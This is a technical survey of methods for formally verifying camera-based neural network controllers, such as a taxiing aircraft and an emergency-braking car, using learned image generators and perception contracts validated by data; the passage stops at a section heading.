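# Verifying vision-based controllers with perception models validated by data

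## Why a camera in the loop needs an abstract model

In a vision-based controller, a neural network estimates a machine's position from a camera image, and a control law turns the estimate into a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers build such controllers for cars, drones and taxiing aircraft. Formally verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the machine cannot enter an unsafe condition from any starting point in a stated range. Mature methods exist for proving this about classical controllers, which work from directly measured positions and speeds. These methods do not work when the controller relies on a camera, because the proof would have to cover every image the camera might deliver, and nobody has a formula for those images.

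Testing alone can miss failures. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a small network to keep a simulated aircraft on its taxiway and ran it 400 times under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than 1.015 m from the centre. They then searched for sequences of slightly altered images that would make the same controller fail. One sequence, in which no pixel changed by more than 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, took the aircraft more than 10 m off centre in 26 steps. They found no failure with a limit of 0.027, but this does not prove that none exists.

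Researchers replace the camera, or the camera and its network, with a simpler model called a perception abstraction, then prove the system safe with that model in place. The proof applies to the model, and only data can show how far it also holds for the vehicle. Some groups train a second neural network to generate images and measure how close these are to real ones. Others state limits on the network's estimates and test those limits on samples. A third approach is to count how often each misreading occurs and use the counts to build an interval Markov model, a finite model whose probabilities are known only to within a range. Other groups use conformal prediction, which ranks past errors to bound the next one.

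### The loop in four equations

Let xₖ be the state at time step k, meaning the few physical quantities, such as position and speed, that the safety requirement mentions. The closed loop is the cycle in which the controller's action changes the state and the state changes the next image. Four equations describe it:

- next state: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)
- image: oₖ = q(xₖ, eₖ)
- estimate: yₖ = N(oₖ)
- action: uₖ = h(yₖ)

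Here f is the vehicle's physics as an update rule, q is the camera, N is the perception network and h is the control law. eₖ stands for the environment, meaning light, weather, dirt on the lens and anything else that affects the picture. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four steps without a separate symbol for the environment. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) includes the environment and combines the steps into one equation, which in this notation is xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, h(N(q(xₖ, eₖ)))).

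Engineers know all four of these functions except the camera function q. f comes from physics, the designer chose h, and N, however large, is stored in a file.

Errors also spread through the loop, because a wrong estimate changes the action, which changes the next state and therefore the next image. A network can score well on a fixed set of test images and still steer the vehicle to places where its estimates are poor.

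### Reachable sets and the missing formula

The reachable set Rₖ holds every state the vehicle can be in at step k. It begins with R₀, the set of allowed starting states, and grows by the rule

Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, h(N(q(x, e)))) : x in Rₖ, e in E },

where E contains every environment that the safety claim covers. The vehicle is safe up to a chosen horizon if none of these sets touches the unsafe states, for instance positions beyond the edge of a runway.

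Tools can rarely compute Rₖ exactly, so they compute a larger set that certainly contains it. Such a computation is sound, meaning that it may include impossible behaviours but never omits one that is possible under its model. It can therefore prove that a system is safe, but a failed proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) divides the states of a taxiing aircraft into small cells and colours a cell grey if the computation guarantees safety. The remaining cells are red, which means "inconclusive". An aircraft starting in a red cell may be safe, since the enlarged set may touch the runway's edge even if Rₖ does not.

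To apply the rule, a tool needs the set of images that q can produce from a given set of states. The proof stops at this step, partly because there are so many possible images. Even after heavy shrinking, the images in Katz and colleagues' problem have 128 pixels, and a grid that only halved each pixel's range would have 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3 × 10³⁸. A grid over the aircraft's two state variables, with 128 divisions each, has 16,384 cells. More computing power would not solve the larger problem, which is defining the set. Katz and colleagues point out that one would have to define all the images in pixel space that look like a runway. In Cai and colleagues' driving example, nobody can write down the set "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", because the picture depends on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

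For simple scenes, an exact geometric camera model can map the system's state to an image, and some earlier proofs rely on one. Katz and colleagues doubt that such a mapping exists for most real scenes. Another approach is to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels of a recorded image barely change the network's output. Verification tools do this well, but Julian and colleagues note that local robustness describes the network at one moment and doesn't cover the behaviour of the closed loop. It also applies only to images close to those already recorded.

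### Two benchmarks: a taxiing aircraft and a braking car

Two test problems recur throughout this literature. In the first, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A camera on the right wing supplies one image a second, which software crops and shrinks from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones. The state has two parts. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, a 2024 paper on assuring a similar system, defines crosstrack error as the horizontal distance between the runway centreline and the aircraft's long axis, and heading error as the angle between the two. With p for the first (crosstrack position) and θ for the second, the dynamics in steps of 0.05 s are

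p ← p + 5 · 0.05 · sin θ

θ ← θ + (5/5) · 0.05 · tan φ

where φ is the steering angle and the fraction is the speed over the 5 m between front and back wheels. The network estimates both parts of the state, and the control law is φ = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ). The aircraft fails if it strays more than 10 m from the centreline.

The control law appears in print without units. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists the heading in radians, but the published code, *CS236G_VerifyGAN* (Katz, Corso and Strong), describes the network's training labels as metres and degrees. In radians, an offset of 10 m would call for a steering angle of 7.4, more than a full turn, whereas 7.4 degrees is an ordinary correction. A short calculation with the linearised dynamics and one update a second also supports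 degrees, since small deviations from the centreline grow by more than half every second in radians but shrink by about 23 percent in degrees. So the estimates enter the law in metres and degrees, and φ comes out in degrees.

Julian and colleagues' original version of this benchmark used a different control law, which output a rudder command. The benchmark is commonly called TaxiNet, but that name also refers to another network, which a Boeing team gave to researchers at Berkeley. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) studies that second network. It does the same job, but numbers from one network do not carry over to the other.

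The second problem is emergency braking, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the car's speed v. The controller receives the true speed but only an estimate of d from the camera image. Every 0.05 s, a second neural network chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1. Akinwande and colleagues took the constants from the released model, in which the car slows at 2.53 m/s² with no braking command and by a further 5.40 m/s² at full command.

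These constants limit what any controller can do. At full braking, 7.93 m/s², a car needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, which is about 25 m from 20 m/s and 57 m from 30 m/s. The usual test region covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, and in a little over 31 percent of it no controller could stop the car in time, however accurate its perception. A verifier that leaves a third of this region unproven may therefore have proven safety in nearly all of the region where it is possible.

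### Two places to cut the loop

Since q is the only unknown, the most direct fix is to replace it alone. An image generator is a learned function G(x, z) that produces an image from a state x and a few extra inputs z, called latents, which represent variation that the state does not determine. The real network N stays in place, so the action becomes h(N(G(x, z))), a function of a few numbers with known ranges that existing tools can analyze. Katz and colleagues introduced this approach for the taxiing problem. The analysis covers the actual network, including any odd reactions it has to the generated images. However, the tool must handle two networks at once, which makes the problem larger, and the guarantee covers only the images that G can produce. Akinwande and colleagues, who use the same approach, state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

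The other cut removes the camera and the network together. If c(x) is the part of the state that the network is supposed to estimate, then

yₖ = c(xₖ) + vₖ, with |vₖ| ≤ b,

and the proof no longer mentions images at all. It lets vₖ take any value up to b at every step and checks that the loop survives. The bound may also vary with the state. A perception contract is a map of this kind, from each true state to a set of estimates that the network must stay within and that is tight enough to keep the loop safe. Data for this cut are easier to interpret, because one compares estimated positions with true positions rather than pictures with pictures. On the other hand, the model throws away every regularity in the errors. If the network always misreads to the left, a model that permits errors on both sides at any moment is needlessly pessimistic.

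Both cuts require the model to allow, in every state of the computed reachable set, every action that the real camera and network can cause there. If it does, the proof transfers to the vehicle. With the first cut, the generated pictures need not match real ones pixel by pixel, as long as they lead to a wide enough range of actions. No one can prove outright that the model allows every such action, since that would again require q.

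### One metre of error in the taxiing loop

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and for one image the network's estimate of p is 1 m too large. The control law then sets φ = −0.74°. The controller holds this angle for a full second, and the heading turns by 0.037° in each 0.05 s step. By the end of that second, the heading has turned by 0.74° and the aircraft has drifted 3 cm to the side.

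After the mistake ends, the aircraft keeps drifting because it still points slightly outward. Even if every later estimate is perfect, the offset reaches 8 cm after two seconds and peaks near 11 cm after four before it fades. If the network makes the same error every second, the aircraft settles where the estimated offset is zero, which is a true offset of 1 m. In the linearised dynamics, no other sequence of errors within ±1 m produces a noticeably larger offset, so a bound of b = 1 m is harmless for an aircraft that starts near the middle of a runway with 10 m on either side.

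*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compares taxiing by camera with taxiing by an ideal sensor and finds that the vision module adds safety violations, especially near the left and right boundaries of the runway. The safety margin is smallest there, so a bound on perception error has to be judged together with the states in which it applies.

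The same example shows where over-approximation comes from. If the error can be anything between −1 m and +1 m for one second, the heading ends between −0.74° and +0.74° and the position between −3 cm and +3 cm. The two are correlated, since an aircraft that has drifted right is also pointing right. A tool that stores the two ranges as a rectangle also includes the impossible corners, such as 3 cm to the right while pointing left. The result is sound but slightly too large, and the next step starts from this enlarged set.

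At 20 m/s, the braking car travels 1 m in a single control period. The harm done by an error of that size depends on the braking network, which has no simple gains to multiply by, so calculating the harm requires software rather than hand calculation.

### Perception as a noisy sensor

The second cut comes from control theory. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, considered a vehicle with known linear dynamics and an unknown map from state to image. They trained a network to recover part of the state and treated its output as a reading from an ordinary sensor with an error e. Control engineers have long known how to design for bounded sensor noise, so the remaining problem was to bound e. This problem is circular because a trained network is accurate near its training data, and the vehicle stays near that data only if the network is accurate.

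Two inequalities break the circle. Let R₀ be the largest error on the training data, and S the rate at which the error can grow with distance from the nearest training state, valid out to some radius r. Let D be how far the vehicle would stray from the training states with perfect perception, and Φ the gain, the factor by which the loop amplifies perception errors into deviations of the state. Then

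error ≤ R₀ + S · distance,

distance ≤ D + Φ · error.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives distance ≤ (D + Φ·R₀) / (1 − S·Φ), provided S·Φ is below 1. If this result is also no larger than r, the vehicle never leaves the region where the first inequality holds, so both bounds hold. For example, with S = 0.2, D = 0.5 m and R₀ = 0.1 m, the bound on the vehicle's distance from its training data is 1.2 m for a controller with gain Φ = 2 and 4.5 m for Φ = 4. At Φ = 5 there is no bound. In practice, the faster perception degrades, the less sensitive the control law should be.

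Dean and colleagues tested this on images of a moving white circle and on dashboard pictures from the driving simulator CARLA. Controllers designed with the extra condition stayed in a bounded neighbourhood of the training data. Standard designs drifted away from the data until perception failed, and the control loop then failed too. The guarantee rests on some strong assumptions. The main analysis assumes that the state alone determines the image, which excludes changes in lighting. Estimating S from samples also requires a margin that depends on a smoothness constant nobody can observe directly. Later work loosened the setting. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) describes a sequel that uses robust barrier functions, a design method that keeps a system inside a safe region despite uncertainty about its state. Geng and colleagues also name perception-based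 robust control as the model for their four equations.

### Independent draws, confidence and distribution shift

Later methods mostly replace the smoothness assumption with statistical assumptions. Most of them assume independent draws, meaning that each recorded run comes from the same source as the others and no run influences another. Frames within a run are not independent, since two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames for their braking model, but in only 240 runs, each with a single sun height, so they have 240 draws for any question about sunlight. They therefore split their data by run, so that no test frame comes from a run the model was trained on.

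Confidence is the probability, over the draw of the data, that a statement computed from the data is true. It accounts for the possibility that the recorded runs were lucky ones. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that checks neural networks by sampling, applies this to the taxiing benchmark. The aircraft starts 5 m off centre with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise disturbs every pixel. The requirement is that, 100 m further on, the aircraft is within 1 m of the centreline with probability at least 90 percent. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality compares the fraction of n independent samples that end within a given distance of the centreline with the true probability of doing so. The chance that the two differ by more than ε for at least one distance is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For a margin ε of 0.1 and a chance of 0.001, n must be at least 381, the number *SAVER* uses, which gives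 a confidence of 99.9 percent. *SAVER* found that the aircraft could not meet the requirement with the noise.

Coverage, the probability that a bound holds for a new run, is separate from confidence. Geng and colleagues use "confidence" for both, so readers have to check which one a given percentage measures.

All these figures are reliable only if the conditions of use resemble the source of the data. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Katz and colleagues took their training pictures from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and more pictures of that stretch would give no information about another airport. A change of controller can also cause a shift. Dean and colleagues observe that if engineers collect data with one controller and use them to build a second, the second will take the vehicle through different states, so the camera will produce different images from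 those used to derive the error bound.

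## Proofs over learned image generators

Feeding the output of an image generator G into the perception network N gives a single network that takes the state x and the latents z as inputs and has the image as an intermediate layer. In the taxiing problem, this reduces the input from 128 pixels to four numbers (p, θ and two latents).

### Building the generator and joining it to the controller

Katz and colleagues trained their generator as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator G turns a state x and random latents z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is from the real data. Training adjusts D to distinguish real images from generated ones, and adjusts G to minimize log(1 − D(G(x, z), x)), which is small when D assigns generated images a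 high probability of being real.

The "real" images were rendered by the X-Plane simulator. The training set held 10,000 of them, at states spread evenly over positions p from −11 to 11 m and headings θ from −30 to 30 degrees. Two latent variables, each between −1 and 1, represent what can change in the image while p and θ stay the same. On a straight runway this is mostly the distance travelled, which determines whether the camera faces a dash of the centreline or a gap.

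This first generator was convolutional, and most verification tools of the time accepted only plain layered networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a smaller replacement with four hidden layers of 256 units. When they trained it against the discriminator, it collapsed and produced only the gaps between dashes, so a proof over it would have covered a runway with no dashes. They kept a version trained to reproduce the larger generator's output, which came close to the true images.

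They then divided the state space into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47 degrees, and processed every cell c in four steps:

1. Find φ_min and φ_max, the smallest and largest values of h(N(G(x, z))) over all states x in the cell and all latents z in their box.
2. Move the edges of the cell. For a time step of 0.05 s the new upper edges are p_max + 0.25 · sin θ_max and θ_max + 0.05 · tan φ_max, and the lower edges follow from the minima. The steering angle stays the same for 20 such steps.
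3. Mark every cell that overlaps the resulting rectangle as a possible successor of c.
4. Give each cell beyond the runway's edge the value 1 and all others 0. Then raise a cell to 1 if any of its successors has the value 1, and repeat until nothing changes.

Cells that still have the value 0 are safe for all time, because no chain of successors leads from them off the runway.

Step 1 uses the verification tool. If the input a of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the tool encloses the unit's graph between two straight lines, for instance (a + 1)/2 above and 0 below. At a = 0 this enclosure allows outputs up to 0.5, although the unit outputs 0. The tool can pass straight lines through many layers with little compute, but the bounds get looser along the way. Splitting the input region into smaller pieces narrows the range at each unit and brings the lines closer to the graph. Katz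 and colleagues kept splitting until the bounds lay within 10⁻⁴ of the true optimum.

The controller passed for every starting position on the runway, provided the initial heading error was reasonably small. The inconclusive cells inside the runway lie near its edge with the aircraft pointing outward, probably because it has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also followed the set of all starts within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centreline. After 16 seconds, the set had shrunk to a small region around the centreline, and it stayed there.

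### Comparing generated images with simulator images

The proof covers the pictures that G can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how many of the simulator's pictures G can approximate. For each training image oᵢ with state xᵢ they computed

dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(xᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖,

the Euclidean distance from the image to the nearest one that the generator can produce. The fraction of images with dᵢ below a chosen limit is their recall. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black, though in practice the difference is usually spread over the whole picture. The collapsed generator scored clearly worse. For the version they kept, the worst match was a picture from near the edge of the state space in which the runway's edge line sat at a slightly wrong angle.

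Recall is a suitable metric because it measures how many real images the generator fails to produce. Those missing images leave cases the proof doesn't cover, whereas extra, unrealistic images make the proof harder but leave it valid. However, Katz and colleagues computed recall on the generator's training images, where one would expect the best scores. They also found that the perception network's estimates had similar noise on real and generated images, and that simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions looked alike with both.

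### Unrolling several steps into one network

The four-step method is sound but pessimistic, and Cai and colleagues traced the pessimism to two sources. One-step error comes from steps 1 and 2. Because φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, the largest steering angle in a cell occurs at its smallest p and θ, yet step 2 adds that angle to the largest θ. Even with perfect perception, this rule gives a cell 0.47 degrees wide a width of 0.80 degrees one second later, but the true width is 0.39 degrees. Multi-step error comes from step 3, which rounds outward to whole cells, so the next step starts from a larger set than the one just computed.

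To reduce one-step error, they put the vehicle's dynamics inside the network, so the tool bounds the next state directly and keeps the link between a state and the action it causes. Their first attempt on the taxiing aircraft failed because the tool's initial rough bounds on φ were so wide that tan φ could be infinite. They then switched to star sets, which preserve the link by describing the reachable states as linear functions of the starting point. They also replaced sin and tan with straight-line approximations plus an interval for the error. For one example cell, the number of possible successors fell from 18 to 13.

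Cai and colleagues unrolled the loop to reduce multi-step error, chaining several copies of the generator, controller and dynamics into one long network. The tool then rounds to cells only once every few steps. After two steps from the same example cell, the original method reached 55 cells, the composed one-step method 40 and the two-step method 25. Over the whole run, the reachable set settled at 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively. When they doubled the height and width of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The two-step method took about 3,955 hours of computing, against 51 for the one-step method, and each further step adds two more latents to the input.

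Unrolling helps far more with the braking car, which has 32 × 32 pixel images, convolutional networks, and 10,000 cells measuring 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. With one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even with the obstacle 60 m away and the car barely moving. The benchmark's constants explain why. In the slowest row of cells, the speed lies between 0 and 0.3 m/s. One control period without braking lowers 0.3 m/s to 0.17 m/s, which is in the same row, so rounding raises it back to 0.3 m/s. The car moves at most 1.5 cm in that period, but if it starts at the edge nearest the obstacle, it enters the next cell, and rounding adds that cell's full 60 cm. In the model, the car therefore moves forward one cell per step and never stops. Two periods without braking lower the speed to 0.05 m/s, so light braking is enough to prove a stop before any rounding happens.

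Unrolling two steps verified 384 cells, and unrolling three verified 2,669. Simulation, with 5,000 runs from each cell, found collisions from 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 stayed unresolved. Most of the collisions were unavoidable for the controller, since under the benchmark's braking constants about 3,300 cells contain some state from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision. Unrolling a fourth step was impractical because the composed network became too slow to analyze.

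The unresolved share depends heavily on the method. When Cai and colleagues slowed the controller from 20 to 10 decisions a second, the unresolved share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 percent, even though simulation found 1.7 percent more unsafe cells. At 5 decisions a second, the unresolved share was 3.5 percent. It falls because the analysis rounds less often when the controller makes fewer decisions. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) instead analyzed the taxiing generator with a controller that acts continuously. They fitted a linear model to the joined network in each cell, added enough uncertainty to cover the model's error, and passed the result to a tool for differential equations. This avoids the rounding that accumulates as control periods get shorter, but existing network verifiers had difficulty with some of the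 checks needed to make the linear models sound.

The proof behind the braking figures also covers a very small set of images. In Cai and colleagues' architecture, the generator's four latents come from a standard normal distribution, but the proof lets each of them range only from −0.01 to 0.01. Four normal draws all fall in that range about four times in a billion, so the proof covers hardly more than one image per distance. Cai and colleagues write that wider latent ranges will need further improvements in scalability.

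### Latents with a physical meaning

A GAN's latents also have no units, so an engineer cannot tell which weather is covered by a proof for all latents between −0.8 and 0.8. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model, an image generator whose latents are physical quantities. In the colour version of the braking problem, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees.

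Their generator first turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 × 4 positions with 32 channels. Three stages then double the resolution, up to 32 × 32. The latents act only near the end, through two modulations of the form

m ← (1 + γ(z)) · m + β(z),

where m is one channel of the last feature map or of the image, and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. Each latent can therefore brighten, dim or shift a whole channel, while the state alone fixes where things appear. Both modulations start at zero effect, so training begins with a generator that ignores the sun and adds lighting afterwards. The network has 28,591 parameters, and training takes about 30 seconds on one GPU.

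A verifier has to bound the product of γ(z) and m, both of which vary. If a is at least a₁ and b is at least b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁. This bound and three others like it, called the McCormick relaxation, enclose the product between linear functions. Standard tools can bound every other operation in the model. Akinwande and colleagues left out normalization that divides by a number computed from the input, because tools bound these divisions loosely.

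A low sun also lengthens shadows, which this design can represent only by fading one fixed pattern into another, because it applies changes to whole channels. How much this limitation matters for the braking car depends on whether its perception network reacts to shadows.

### Five analyses on one grid

Akinwande and colleagues also built a new verification procedure and first tested it on the grey generator released by Cai and colleagues, with the same 10,000 cells and the same narrow latent box. The verification covers 238 steps, or 11.9 s, which is just long enough for a car to coast to a stop from 30 m/s.

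The procedure begins with falsification because it takes little compute. A program simulates 5,000 random starts and latents for each cell, rechecks any collisions in higher precision and marks the cell as falsified if one is confirmed. A falsified cell may still contain safe states, but marking all of it unsafe avoids overstating the verified region. The other cells go to forward analysis, which bounds the images, actions and next states step by step. If these bounds don't prove a cell safe, refinement tunes the slopes of the enclosing lines and cuts the cell into up to 6 × 6 pieces, or 12 × 12 for three of the cells. Symbolic analysis then unrolls several steps at once, much as Cai and colleagues did. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes all states that could lead to it within the remaining time. If the forward set at some intermediate step does not overlap those states,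 the cell is safe.

This settled every cell, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464. Forward analysis verified 2,208 cells, refinement 551, symbolic analysis 3 and backward analysis 3,774. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why symbolic analysis contributes so little. The order may be part of the reason, since symbolic analysis receives only the cells that forward analysis and refinement could not settle, but backward analysis runs even later and settles thousands.

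The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, which Cai and colleagues' appendix reports for a controller making 10 decisions a second. The bounding software uses single precision, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim soundness against its rounding errors. The result does show that the looseness of earlier verifiers caused the whole 38 percent gap, but it shows much less about cameras because the latents stay within ±0.01.

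For colour images they used their own generator, a world model, because verifying the released colour GAN, which has 3.86 million parameters, needed more memory than their GPU had. With the world model, the procedure verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825 cells. They estimate that the full grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

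They also had to change the controller, because the released colour benchmark reads distances with an attention network, a type for which no efficient bounds exist. They trained a convolutional network to replace it. In a test of 10 GPU-hours per network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. The partial proof holds for the convolutional network, which is less accurate. Its average distance error on held-out frames was 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

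### What a pixel score says about control error

Akinwande and colleagues compared their generators with the GANs on held-out simulator frames, using two scores. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, here 7 × 7 pixels, by their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ₁₂:

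SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)),

with two small constants C₁ and C₂ that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

| Problem | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small GAN distilled from it | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
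| Taxiing | World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is convincing within its limits, since the distilled GAN did worse even though its training data included the test frames. The braking comparison is less fair. The colour world model received the true height of the sun for each frame, while the GANs' latents were fixed at the centre of their range. The world models' training objective also includes SSIM itself. The GANs' training pictures are unpublished, so part of their poor score may reflect a difference between two sets of simulated scenes.

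Neither score measures agreement in the actions, which is what the proof requires. Julian and colleagues drove the taxiing aircraft off its runway, under the benchmark's earlier control law, without changing any pixel by more than 0.028. The best taxiing generator in the table has a root-mean-square error of 0.032, which is larger than any pixel change in that attack. Most errors of this size are harmless, because the attack needed a particular pattern that an ordinary modelling error is unlikely to match. But a harmful pattern and a harmless one can get the same score. A generator can also score badly for getting the colour of the sky wrong, even if the perception network ignores the sky.

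Akinwande and colleagues plot the perception network's estimates on real and generated frames against the true state, as a median with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The band leaves out half the frames, including all the extreme misreadings, which are the most likely to cause a crash.

A more direct check would be to run the perception network on each held-out frame and count how often the resulting action falls outside the interval from φ_min to φ_max, which the verifier already computes for that frame's cell. Each frame outside the interval would be an actual case that the proof does not cover. None of the three teams reports this count.

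Even a perfect count would not be a formal guarantee. There is no formula for the camera, so the comparison has to use samples, and any conclusion from them depends on an assumption about where they come from. Cai and colleagues state that a safe result with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. All of these generators learned from X-Plane or CARLA, so the pixel scores measure only the gap between generator and simulator, not the gap between simulator and reality. Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step.

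### What the latent box leaves out

Katz and colleagues first let their two latents range from −1 to 1, as in training. In early verification runs, the generator often produced images with artifacts near the edges of that range, so they narrowed it to ±0.8, which removed 36 percent of the latent box's area. They report that this did not significantly degrade recall, which is the right thing to check. But they changed the model after seeing verification results, and anyone who does the same when reusing the method should measure recall on fresh images afterward.

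A box with physical units has the advantage of being easier to criticize. For example, limiting the sun's height to between 0 and 90 degrees excludes night. Akinwande and colleagues list lighting and weather as the variation a camera faces in the braking problem, but their model has no latent variable for rain, fog, a dirty lens or a different car ahead, and all the frames come from a single simulated town. A generator without memory also misses effects that depend on earlier frames, such as a camera still adjusting its exposure after leaving a tunnel.

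During verification the latents may take new values at every step. Akinwande and colleagues recorded each training run with one fixed sun, but their proof must hold even if the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. Constant suns are among the allowed sequences, so a cell that passes is also safe under every constant sun. The extra sequences make the proof harder. They also make failures less informative, since a collision that occurs only when the sun jumps will never happen on a road.

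Simulation has the opposite weakness when it draws new latents at each step, because it tends to average out the persistent errors that lighting causes. Suppose the network overestimates the distance over a tenth of the sun's range. If a test program draws a new sun value at each step, all 20 draws in one second of driving fall in that tenth with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the value stays fixed for the whole second, the probability is one in ten. The averaging doesn't affect the verified cells, but in an unresolved cell, the absence of a simulated crash is weaker evidence of safety than it would seem from the number of runs.

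### Autoencoders and exact renderers

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the set of images with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each driving image into a few latents, eight in one example, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. They group the training images by steering action, sample latents for each group, and take the convex hull of the samples. A verifier then checks that for every point in a group's hull, the controller responds to the decoded image with an action from that group. To cover disturbances, they retrain the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or added motion blur.

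They connect reconstructed images to the originals by assuming that the controller's outputs on the two differ by at most ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1 percent of the output. One can measure this difference on recorded images, but the bound remains an assumption for all others. The shapes are also small because the method keeps only samples within two standard deviations of the group's mean. If the eight latents were independent and equally spread, a ball of that radius would hold only 14 percent of the probability. The method leaves out the vehicle's dynamics, so it checks single decisions and not the closed loop.

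*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids the learned generator by computing bounds on a renderer. It represents a three-dimensional scene with Gaussian splats, which are coloured, partly transparent blobs that software can fit to photographs. For a whole range of camera positions and angles, the program computes lower and upper limits on the colour of every pixel, and these limits are sound for that scene. For a model bulldozer at 80 × 80 pixels, with the camera position uncertain by up to 10 cm, this took 45 minutes. The average gap between the limits was 0.85, compared with 0.31 among sampled images, on a scale where 1.73 means that a pixel could have any colour. In an airport scene at 160 × 160 pixels, one range of camera positions took 20 minutes, so a grid of 16,384 cells would need about 5,500 hours at that rate. The paper bounds the images but does not verify the closed-loop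 system. Because the blobs are fitted to pictures, it is still uncertain how well the scene matches the world, though a scene fitted to photographs of one runway is easier to inspect than the weights of a GAN.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) analyze the full closed loop, but for much simpler images. They divide each image into objects, such as the two arms of a simulated double pendulum, and treat each object's appearance as a rotated or shifted copy of a fixed picture, so a known formula gives an arm's pixels from its angle. They compute linear bounds on each pixel, blend the objects back into one image, and pass the bounds through the controller and the dynamics to get the next reachable set. For the double pendulum at 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the image takes about 26 seconds per step. The reachable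 sets stay useful for several steps and then loosen, faster at higher resolution.

Estornell and colleagues note that methods with learned generators may not enclose all reachable states, whereas their own sets do, given the drawing formula. They also acknowledge that real-world use would need a separate guarantee for the step from simulation to reality, and that their method only works when a scene divides into distinct objects.

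## Perception contracts fitted to data and tested by sampling

A perception contract replaces both the camera and the perception network with a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x. The proof then doesn't have to propagate bounds through every layer of the network, as proofs over image generators do. Images are needed only to check that the network's actual estimates stay inside M(x).

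### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract by two conditions, for a chosen set of states X, a set of environments E and a set of starting states:

- conformance: for every x in X and every e in E, the estimate N(q(x, e)) lies in M(x)
- correctness: from every starting state, the loop stays safe if the controller receives any estimate in M(x) at each step

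Either condition is easy to meet alone. Every network conforms to a contract that permits all estimates, but no controller is safe when the estimates can be arbitrary. A contract that permits only the true value is correct for any controller that works with perfect perception, but no network conforms to it.

Together, conformance and correctness imply safety by induction. If the vehicle is in the reachable set computed with M, conformance puts its next estimate inside M(x), so its next state is also in the reachable set, and correctness keeps that set away from the unsafe states. Conformance therefore has to hold wherever the vehicle goes, which is unknown until the proof is done. Li and colleagues raise this apparent circularity and answer that a crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough. The induction also permits a tighter choice, the reachable set computed with M, because a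 vehicle whose estimates have conformed so far cannot have left that set.

Software can prove correctness, because it does not involve the camera function q. Conformance does, so testers can only sample it.

### Sizing the set by the safety requirement

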